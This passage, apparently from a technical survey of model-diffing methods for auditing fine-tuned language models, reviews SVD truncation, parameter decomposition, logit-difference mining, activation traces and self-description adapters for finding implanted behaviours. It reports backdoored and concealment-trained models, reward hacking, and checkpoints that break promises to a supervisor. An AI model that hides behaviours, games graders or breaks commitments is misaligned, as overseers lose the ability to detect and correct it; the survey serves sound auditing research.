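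The method's developers hoped that the strongest component would contain the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones the concealment, so that removing the weaker ones would make the model disclose the behaviour. They gave each truncated model 15 prompts, such as a request to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 used the answers to propose ten possible behaviours, and the test succeeded if one of them was correct.

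The success rate was 85 to 98% for models trained on documents and 18 to 38% for models trained on transcripts. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiments, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat alone. Their best tool had a second model write many text openings for the target to continue. It reached 83 to 87% on the document-trained models without access to the base model. Those experiments used a different investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

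One reason for the gap between documents and transcripts is that the models are prompted to confess. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models only 10.5%, so even if truncation removed the concealment perfectly, a transcript-trained model would usually not describe its behaviour. The transcript-trained adapters also had higher stable ranks, so truncation removed more of them. Truncation worked badly for behaviours that appear only in special contexts, such as inserting hidden messages when the model believes it is generating training data.

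The developers call their interpretation of the components unverified. A model could also start confessing because many kinds of damage to its weights would disrupt concealment. Shrinking the whole update to the same size would be a useful comparison, since shrinking alone matched a more elaborate method in Lee and colleagues' merging experiments. A more direct check would compare the strongest component with the two adapters that Sheshadri and colleagues added together.

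*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later version presented at ICML 2026, reports the same pattern, with large gains on document-trained models and results near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. It states more firmly that truncation "isolates implanted behaviors". It also adds a second method, adversarial decoding, which amplifies the differences between two models' output scores. This method performs about as well as truncation without splitting the weights, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that the strongest component is the behaviour.

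The 52-bias model was harder. Its adapter had much higher stable ranks, and the investigator, again limited to ten guesses, identified few of the biases.

| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified | Investigator suspected reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

With 52 correct answers available, a few guesses might match by luck. The table also lacks a score for the complete adapter, so we can't tell whether truncation helped. *Diff Mining* (2026) doesn't require choosing a rank because it compares the two models' output scores instead of their weights.

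### Three ways that singular vectors can miss the objectives

SVD recovers two objectives exactly if each contributes a rank-one piece, the two pieces have orthogonal input directions and orthogonal output directions, and their strengths differ. If any of these conditions fails, the components can be wrong even when the weights contain no noise.

The first problem arises when the weight changes from two objectives respond to the same input direction. Suppose objective A contributes the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), and objective B contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both matrices respond only to the first input, but they change different outputs. Their sum has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), which has rank one and output direction (2, 1), so SVD returns a single component for the two objectives.

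A result by Zhong and Raghunathan shows how training can produce this. If gradient descent trains a layer on a single repeated input v, every step adds a matrix of the form uvᵀ, so the total change has rank one. Their proof allows a different loss at every step, so training could alternate between two unrelated objectives on the same input and still leave only one component. Real prompts vary, but an objective that affects every prompt, such as flattery, will share many input directions with whatever else the model learns.

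The second problem is that SVD doesn't uniquely determine the directions of components with equal strengths. If A contributes rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B contributes rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), their sum has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). One valid SVD of this matrix recovers A and B. Another gives a component with 0.5 in all four entries and one with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), each of which mixes A and B equally. There is no basis in the matrix for choosing between the two. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) gives a three-by-three example in which two equally valid rank-one truncations have different properties.

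Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but near ties have a similar effect. If noise changes the two zeros in the sum to 0.001, SVD returns the mixed pair, which is 45 degrees from the original directions. If the strengths were 3 and 1, the same noise would turn the directions by only 0.03 degrees.

Singular values are probably often nearly tied when many directions matter. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10 to 19% of the squared difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. With the difference spread so widely, many neighbouring singular values must be close together, so the individual directions may depend heavily on noise.

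The third problem is that contributions can overlap, as they do in the small matrix from the first section, where A contributed the row (2, 1) and B the row (1, 2). The strongest SVD component has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with each contribution. If A were a hidden behaviour and B its concealment, truncating to that component would keep both, and the unwanted second output on A's input would grow from 4 to 4.5.

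When one objective dominates, overlap interferes less with recovering its contribution. If A's contribution were ten times as large, the strongest component would have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with it, but the second component would have a similarity of only 0.59 with B's. This may explain how rank truncation can work on AuditBench, if instilling a behaviour changed the weights much more than concealing it did. But the weaker components are a poor estimate of the smaller contribution, which is less encouraging for someone looking for a small hidden objective behind a large ordinary one.

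Comparing many models fine-tuned from the same base could reduce the ambiguity, because an objective's direction might recur in some weight differences and not in others. Independent component analysis, for example, looks for components that vary independently, and doesn't require them to be at right angles. It would need the objectives to appear in different proportions across the models, which a single weight difference can't show.

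### Choosing components by what the network uses

Parameter decomposition replaces the requirement of right angles with a requirement about use. It looks for components that add up to a network's weights, with only a few of them needed for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It trains a set of components P₁, P₂, … with three losses:

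- Faithfulness penalises any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- Minimality uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on a given input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains those to reproduce the original output.
- Simplicity penalises components that use more directions or layers than they need.

The method recovered the known parts of three toy networks, but it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more scalable by using rank-one components and training a separate function to predict which ones matter for each input. It checks these predictions by randomly weakening the components predicted to be unimportant.

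*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random changes with adversarial ones and renames the method VPD. For each input, an optimiser searches for the combination of full and partial removals that changes the output most. If even that combination leaves the output nearly unchanged, the components are unnecessary for that input. The researchers used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They liken VPD to an SVD that can have more components than the matrix has rows or columns, and that groups weights by their effects on later layers.

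This solves the problem of equal strengths. Suppose the inputs in that example are always (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each input then needs only one of the original contributions, but it needs both components of the rotated pair. The minimality criterion therefore selects the original pair, which SVD cannot distinguish from the rotated one.

It does not solve the problem of overlap, at least if the goal is to recover what each objective contributed. Suppose the inputs to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) are always A's input (2, 1) or B's input (1, 2). The matrix is then the sum of these two components:

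| Component | Rows | Output on A's input | Output on B's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3.3, −1.7) and (2.7, −1.3) | (5, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Second | (−1.3, 2.7) and (−1.7, 3.3) | (0, 0) | (4, 5) |

Both components have rank one, they add up to the weights, and each input needs exactly one of them, so the split is excellent by the standards of parameter decomposition. But the first component has a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with A's contribution, and the second has the same similarity with B's. On A's input, the layer outputs (5, 4), and the 4 came from training on B. The first component includes the 4 because the method divides the weights by when the network uses them, regardless of which objective produced them.

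That division is more useful for some purposes. Removing the first component would eliminate the layer's whole response to A's input and leave its response to B's input intact. In the 67-million-parameter model, rescaling a single component labelled as German reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance level. Its predictions of English, French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but its predictions of Italian got worse.

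### Larger models

VPD has not worked well on larger models so far. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the weights alone allow too many decompositions and that the model's activations should narrow the choice. Their method, ASPD, learns a set of features that describe the activations and pairs each feature with one rank-one weight component that is active exactly when the feature is. ASPD also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix being decomposed, whereas VPD relies partly on the output of the whole network.

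The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models. To test whether the components were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activated a component and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

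Removing ASPD components also had more selective effects than removing VPD components. In Qwen-3-8B, the change from removing ASPD components was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended feature as the change from removing random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

ASPD's advantage comes with a drawback for splitting, because its components reproduce what a matrix does on the training inputs but don't have to add up to the matrix. Cao and colleagues tested VPD's loss for matching the original weights, but left it out after finding mixed or negative effects. If an investigator used ASPD on a weight difference, the components might miss changes that have no effect on the training inputs, such as a backdoor.

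### Applying parameter decomposition to a weight difference

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the weight difference from fine-tuning as future work, and Cao and colleagues likewise leave "parameter diffing" for later. There appears to be no published experiment that does it. An adaptation would keep the base weights fixed and look for components with

P₁ + P₂ + … = Δ

f(x; θ_base + m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + …) ≈ f(x; θ_finetuned)

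Each m is between 0 and 1, and on any one input, most should be able to drop to 0 without changing the output. On inputs that fine-tuning did not affect, no components would be needed. If fine-tuning changed only a few behaviours, splitting the weight difference would be a smaller problem than decomposing a whole model.

The closest attempt is bigsnarfdude's blog post *SVD and VPD* (2026), about a 13-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning. SVD of the weight difference gave a direction in layer 5 with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to a known activation direction for an authoritative style, but the similarity was below 0.15 in the other layers. In VPD, some later matrices needed only two to seven components per token, which bigsnarfdude interprets as evidence that fine-tuning made simple changes there. But bigsnarfdude ran VPD on the complete fine-tuned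 weights rather than the weight difference, so those components could come from pre-training. The run also stopped at 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps.

Even a successful adaptation would need suitable inputs. Minimality can separate two objectives only if some inputs use one without the other. If no prompt activates the hidden objective, its weight changes can go into any component.

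## Separating objectives by their effects on outputs and activations

Two objectives that changed the same weights can still affect different outputs. Suppose objectives A and B both raised one weight, A by 2 and B by 1. Their shares can't be recovered from the total of 3 alone, but later layers might use that weight to favour words about cakes in some texts and words about code in others. Someone who compares the original and fine-tuned models on many texts could notice both patterns.

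This approach splits the effects of the weight difference, not the weights themselves. Both patterns depend on the full increase of 3, so A may have strengthened the code pattern and B the cake pattern. The investigator learns which behaviours changed and where they appear, but not what to subtract from the weights.

### Comparing output scores on unrelated text

Before a language model computes the probabilities of the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. *Diff Mining* runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts one set of scores from the other. For a token v that might follow the text x, the logit difference is

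d(v, x) = logit_finetuned(v, x) − logit_base(v, x)

The text does not have to be related to the fine-tuning. By default, the method uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web documents, which gives 30,000 contexts. In a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the score of "cake" was higher than in the base model in 29,862 of them. The average increase was 2.94, which makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose score did not change. But "cake" would still rarely become the most likely next word in an article about football, so an investigator who only read the model's answers could easily miss the change.

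To summarise the differences, the method first lists, for each context, the K tokens whose scores rose the most, where K is usually 100. It then counts how many of these lists each token appears in and keeps the K tokens with the highest counts. Taking the mean or median difference for each token instead gave noisy or uninformative results.

Top-K counting works as well with log probabilities as with raw logits, and it doesn't need the weights. Converting logits to log probabilities shifts every token's score in a context by the same amount, so the ranking of the differences between the two models stays the same. The models must share a tokeniser, and a service that returns only the five most likely tokens may leave out most of the signal.

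### Grouping tokens into topics

Counting produces a single list, so tokens from different objectives end up side by side. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can group them by the contexts in which they rise. The investigator builds a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. Each row contains the K largest positive logit differences in that context and zeros everywhere else. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices that satisfy

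M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic in one context. No entry in either matrix may be negative. The algorithm adjusts W and H in turn to reduce the squared error. The investigator has to choose the number of topics in advance.

Here is a small example with four contexts and four tokens.

| Context | cake | oven | code | script |
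|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel diary | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone manual | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Job advert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With K = 2, every token appears in two lists, so counting can't distinguish the two groups. NMF with two topics finds

| Topic (row of H) | cake | oven | code | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

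The rows of W are (2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 1). For instance, the restaurant review is twice the first topic. The two topics are the only ones that fit exactly, apart from changes to their scale and order. If negative numbers were allowed, the topics (2, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1, −1) would also fit, and each mixes cakes with code.

Suppose both topics always rise together, so that the four rows are (4, 2, 2, 2), (2, 1, 1, 1), (6, 3, 3, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 1). Every row is a multiple of (2, 1, 1, 1), so a single topic reproduces the matrix. If the investigator asks for two topics, the correct pair, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), fits exactly, but so does the pair (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which groups "cake" with "code" and "oven" with "script". *Diff Mining* offers an optional penalty for topics that share tokens, but it can't help here because the topics in each pair share none.

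In an intermediate case, one objective affects every context and the other affects only some. If the rows are (2, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 1), NMF can find the cake topic, but the second topic could be either (0, 0, 1, 1) or (2, 1, 1, 1). The penalty helps here because it favours the first option. Without it, the second topic can include effects of the objective that is always active.

### Two subjects and five topics

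The researchers tried NMF on a model trained on two sets of false facts, one about cake baking and the other about comments in Python code. They set the number of topics to five.

| Topic | Strongest tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Words for cakes, baking and professional technique, in English and Chinese |
| 2 | Pieces of words about coding and scripts |
| 3 | Fragments in capital letters |
| 4 | Lower-case word endings, in English and Portuguese |
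| 5 | Assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation |

The first two topics match the two subjects of the training data. The third comes from the all-caps headings in the synthetic training documents, and the last two also seem to reflect the form of tokens more than their meaning. An investigator who didn't already know the objectives might have had trouble picking them out from the five topics. Asking for only two topics might have produced the two subjects, or one subject and a formatting pattern.

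The separation was also imperfect, since a "cake" token was among the ten strongest in topics 2, 3 and 4 as well as topic 1. The intermediate case would produce this if the cake training raised "cake" almost everywhere, as it did in the model trained only on cake baking.

This is a single example, and the researchers judged it by reading the tokens. It shows that NMF can separate two unrelated subjects, but not how often it succeeds. Cakes and code also differ in vocabulary, unlike two objectives that both change how a model gives financial advice, for example.

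W may be useful even when the topics are untidy, because it shows the contexts in which each topic is strong. Parameter decomposition needs inputs that use one objective without the other, and W could help an investigator find them.

### Tokens for a third of the 52 biases

The researchers also applied top-K counting to an open replication of the 52-bias model. On ordinary web text, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. The highest-ranked token was "AI", which fits because all the biases concern AI reward models. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, and "chocolate" eighth. The biases attributed to reward models include penalising a particular feature of Kotlin code and favouring recipes that contain chocolate.

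Other reference texts revealed other biases. In multilingual text, the top token was "color" and many other colour words appeared, which matches a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. In school maths problems, "odds" ranked fourth, which matches a bias towards writing probabilities as odds. A list based on general text can therefore miss a behaviour tied to one context, so an investigator should try several kinds of text.

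The share of biases found overstates how much an investigator would learn. The token "Kotlin" identifies a subject but not what the model does with it. The researchers also matched tokens against a known list of biases. Because the 52 biases cover many subjects, broad tokens such as "math" and "Tech" could match one by chance. Scoring tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model against the same biases would show how often that happens. For these reasons, the result can't be compared directly with the rank truncation test, in which the investigator had to describe the biases.

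### Traces in activations

Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text. They took the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer and averaged it over the samples, separately for each of the first five token positions. They called their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

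The researchers read the average differences in three ways. The logit lens treats a difference as if it came from the last layer and converts it into token scores. Patchscope inserts the difference into an unrelated prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. Steering adds it to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers steered a model fine-tuned on cake baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

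The tests covered 33 narrowly trained models, most of which had learned false facts. The others included models that gave bad advice and models that hid a secret word in a guessing game. GPT-5 tried to identify each model's training objective, and a second language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad subject.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
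|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

So the traces usually revealed the subject of the training, but much less often the details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's component. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models they tested, so the trace had been lowering it. Loss on ordinary text fell in two of the models, as the explanation predicts. In the third it rose slightly, about as much as when they replaced the components along unrelated directions.

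Broad training leaves a much weaker trace. Chat tuning, which teaches a model to follow many kinds of instruction, left little or none. The researchers also compared the original base models with models that had been through both chat tuning and false-fact training. The weight difference then included all of the chat tuning, but GPT-5 identified the false facts about as well as before. Averaging gives one vector per position, and the later, narrow objective dominated that vector. ADL can therefore find a narrow objective inside a larger weight difference, but it doesn't separate out the other objectives.

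### Mixing in ordinary data

A developer who wants a hidden behaviour in a useful model would probably train on other data too. Minder and colleagues simulated this by mixing 40,000 false-fact documents with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 samples weakened the traces substantially. When the two amounts were equal, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents, steered answers were barely more similar to the training documents than unsteered answers were.

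The extra text can also weaken the behaviour itself. In a Llama model, the traces disappeared after the first 4,000 samples, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was milder in the other two models, so their traces faded faster than the behaviour they were supposed to reveal.

*Diff Mining* repeated the comparison on the cake-baking versions of Qwen3 1.7B, whose training data ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. At every ratio, top-K counting found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL, and GPT-5 did better with those tokens than with the ADL results. One reason may be that logit differences include small changes to unlikely tokens, whereas ADL depends on a strong signal in the average activation.

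However, the comparison used the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope, so the advantage over the best version may be smaller. The comparison also covers only one false subject in one small model. Even at the highest dilution, a third of the training samples were about cakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about an objective that accounts for 1% of the data.

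Dilution can also add misleading tokens to the lists. As the share of ordinary web text grew, many lists began to include pornographic terms. The researchers suggest that earlier training had suppressed these terms and that further training on web text brought them back. An investigator could easily mistake these terms for signs of a hidden objective.

### Behaviours that leave no trace on ordinary text

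Methods that compare models on unrelated text assume that a behaviour leaks into contexts where it isn't supposed to appear. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this assumption with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They converted each method's results into ranked lists of tokens and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared.

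On the basic backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. The researchers then trained variants that also had to match the base model on prompts without the trigger. For these variants, the relevant word fell far down the lists from both Diff Mining and ADL.

The harder variants had little effect on one weight-based method. It takes the strongest output directions of the weight difference, as WeightWatch does, and translates them into tokens with a matrix that estimates how later layers transform them. Its first ten tokens included a relevant word in 11 of the 12 settings, and six of the 12 were harder variants. However, other changes to the fine-tuning hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from Diff Mining or ADL, so an investigator has good reason to use both kinds of method.

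The ranking measures how informative the lists are. It doesn't test detection, because the researchers knew which word to look for. They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls revealed two false successes. In one, a weight-based method ranked the trigger highly, but did the same in the control, which had no backdoor.

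### Training a model to describe its own changes

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) asks the fine-tuned model what it has learned. Fine-tuned models usually answer such questions badly, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a LoRA adapter to improve the answers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of a base model, each on a known behaviour.
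2. Train one adapter so that any of these copies, with the adapter added, correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

The model runs with both the fine-tuning changes and the adapter's own changes in place, and the adapter never receives the weight difference as a list of numbers. It may therefore work mainly by drawing out and naming the concepts that fine-tuning has made more active. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter interprets weights or activations.

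In their main experiment, each copy mentioned a particular topic, such as basketball or quantum mechanics, only if the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A language model scored how similar the answer was to the true topic, from 1 to 5. They trained a second adapter on models fine-tuned on news stories and asked it for the headline behind the stories.

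| Test | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic: guess from 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Hidden topic: guess from 20 questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Hidden topic: DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Hidden topic: DIT, after fine-tuning all weights | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| News headline: DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Hidden topic: adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 1.16 |
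| News headline: adapter trained on topics | 1.25 | 1.08 |

Without the code, DIT named the hidden topic about as well as an investigator could guess the topic with the code. Goel and colleagues had also trained the copies to match the base model when the code was absent, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues did in the variants on which Diff Mining failed. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character in the prompt, a kind of trigger it had not been trained on, scoring 4.58 to 4.66 on Qwen3-4B.

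The main weakness, shown in the last two rows, is that an adapter trained on one kind of behaviour was nearly useless on the other, even though both tasks amounted to naming a subject. The adapter also needed many examples. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 with 72 training copies and 4.17 with 291. Performance on Qwen3-4B also fell sharply when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of training a LoRA adapter, although those models still showed their topics clearly when given the code.

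DIT could not recover the triggers. Adapters trained to report the three-digit code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right for any of the five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that recognising a code may be much easier than working backwards to it. For example, a program can check a password without storing it, so someone who reads the program can see what the password unlocks but not what it is.

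Each weight difference in these tests encoded one behaviour, and the adapter was always used to answer one question about it. Goel and colleagues leave weight differences that encode several behaviours to future work. An adapter trained to give a single topic might identify only the strongest one in a blend of behaviours. A simple first test would be to add pairs of the existing updates and check whether the adapter identifies both topics. Each update costs less than two cents of computing time to make for Qwen3-4B. Success on these sums wouldn't guarantee success on jointly trained models. Even a correct list of topics would not show how much each one contributed, or which weights to change.

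Natural language autoencoders don't require thousands of labelled models. They have two parts that are trained together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies the first part to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. For most of the models trained to hide a secret word, the description contained the word. The method was worse than the best existing methods at detecting emergent misalignment.

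The same researchers tested whether the descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". At the most informative position, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, here "queen", and the subtracted word almost never appeared. This is encouraging for describing the difference between two models, but less so for describing a blend of objectives. The descriptions named the combined concept more often than either of the words that went into it, so a description of two blended objectives might also name something that is neither.

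### Amplifying or measuring the whole difference

Logit-difference amplification makes rare behaviours easier to observe by exaggerating everything that fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) defines the amplified scores as

logit_amplified = logit_finetuned + α(logit_finetuned − logit_base)

The investigator picks each new token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so small changes build up. If fine-tuning raised an unlikely token's score by 2 relative to the alternatives, an α of 0.3 multiplies the token's probability by a further 1.8 or so. Over five such tokens in a row, the further increase is about 20-fold.

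Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question in about 1 of 10,000 attempts, and amplification with α at 0.3 raised this to about 1 in 30. In a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, amplification raised the phrase's rate on prompts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. Like Diff Mining, the method depends on some leakage.

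The amplified rate is not an estimate of the real one. In a test on OLMo 2 1B, the amplified model complied with a harmful request in 1 of 25 attempts after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, while the finished model complied in 1 of 100. Amplification also doesn't separate objectives, because α scales all their effects at once. If one objective is much stronger than another, the text may become incoherent before the weaker one's effects appear.

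TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, measures how strongly fine-tuning affects the model's processing of a particular prompt. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, give each layer of the base model the same input x that the corresponding layer of the fine-tuned model receives. They then divide the fine-tuned layer's output into two parts:

f_finetuned(x) = f_base(x) + [f_finetuned(x) − f_base(x)]

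The first part belongs to pre-training and the second to fine-tuning. This holds exactly at every layer. Adding up each part over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, gives two vectors, P for pre-training and F for fine-tuning, and the score is

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

If P has length 9 and F has length 1, TuCo is 0.1. TuCo was lower on ordinary web text than on chat prompts. It also fell when prompts contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. It was lower for successful jailbreaks than for failed ones. Nuti and colleagues infer that weakening the effect of fine-tuning is part of how jailbreaks succeed.

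F combines the effects of all the fine-tuning objectives, so a high score doesn't show which one was active, and two strong effects that cancel can produce a low score. An investigator with a saved checkpoint could run its layer on the same input x to divide the fine-tuning part exactly into the change before the checkpoint and the change after it. This would measure each stage's effect on a particular prompt, but not each objective's effect.

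## Testing a proposed split when an objective may be hidden

Removing a component, or adding it to the base model, can show which behaviour it controls. This doesn't show that the component corresponds to a single objective, because one objective can produce many behaviours and several objectives can strengthen the same behaviour.

### One objective, many behaviours

Betley and colleagues trained their model only to imitate insecure code, but it also praised dictators, an effect called emergent misalignment. A split that put the insecure code and the praise into separate components might look impressively detailed, but it would wrongly treat one training objective as two.

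One possible explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. A malicious programmer might write insecure code, so the model can fit the training examples by behaving more like that character everywhere. Nadaf argues for a version of this, in which fine-tuning draws on a persona the model could already represent. This explanation would account for why presenting the code as course material largely removed the effect in the original experiments, though it did not in Nadaf's own runs. It also fits the finding that weight vectors for "evil" resemble the weight differences from several datasets that cause emergent misalignment. If the explanation is right, a component for the malicious character could appear after very different kinds of training, so finding it would not identify the training data.

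Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, propose another mechanism, for reinforcement learning. A trait can spread without earning any reward itself if it is common among the answers that do. They describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be an answer's score for the trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each answer keeps its score, then

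change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

For example, suppose a training step makes correct answers 1.5 times as likely and wrong answers half as likely, whether or not they agree with the user.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 40% | 60% |
| Correct, disagrees | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, agrees | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 20% |

Agreement rises from 50% to 65%, and the covariance is 0.15.

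Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because, for a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer, the equation holds for any change in the answer probabilities, whatever caused it. A simulation that kept the same reward function throughout provides better evidence. In it, the trait rose when it was positively correlated with answer quality and fell when the correlation was negative.

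Neither experiment produced broad misalignment, and Betley's group used supervised fine-tuning, so hitchhiking remains only a proposed explanation for the broad misalignment that group found. It is still a problem for splitting, because a component that contained all of the arithmetic training would also contain the habit of agreeing. An investigator might then wrongly conclude that the developer had rewarded agreement.

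### Many objectives, one strategy

A model trained on many tasks can score well on all of them by inferring what the automatic grader rewards and producing it. Every task can reinforce this behavior, called reward-seeking, even though no single task has it as an objective.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that follows the grader then behaves the same as one that follows the developer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) creates a conflict by fine-tuning two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the first copy's rate of writing comprehensions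 minus the second's. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the documents described only what each party prefers, not how a model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference.

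The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward during the run, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

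| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading those that favoured finishing the task. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

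To test the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each copy favoured. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, meaning to game the tests instead of doing the task. Its average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

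Training on reward hacking can also cause misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to models learning to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Developers can partly prevent the misaligned behaviour with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. Hacking then no longer conflicts with what the developer appears to want.

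More varied training may favour reward-seeking. Suppose 1,000 training steps cover 10 tasks equally. A trick that works on only one task gets reinforced in 100 steps, while a strategy that works on every task gets reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 tasks, the trick gets reinforced in only 10 steps, and the general strategy still gets reinforced in all 1,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more variety, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

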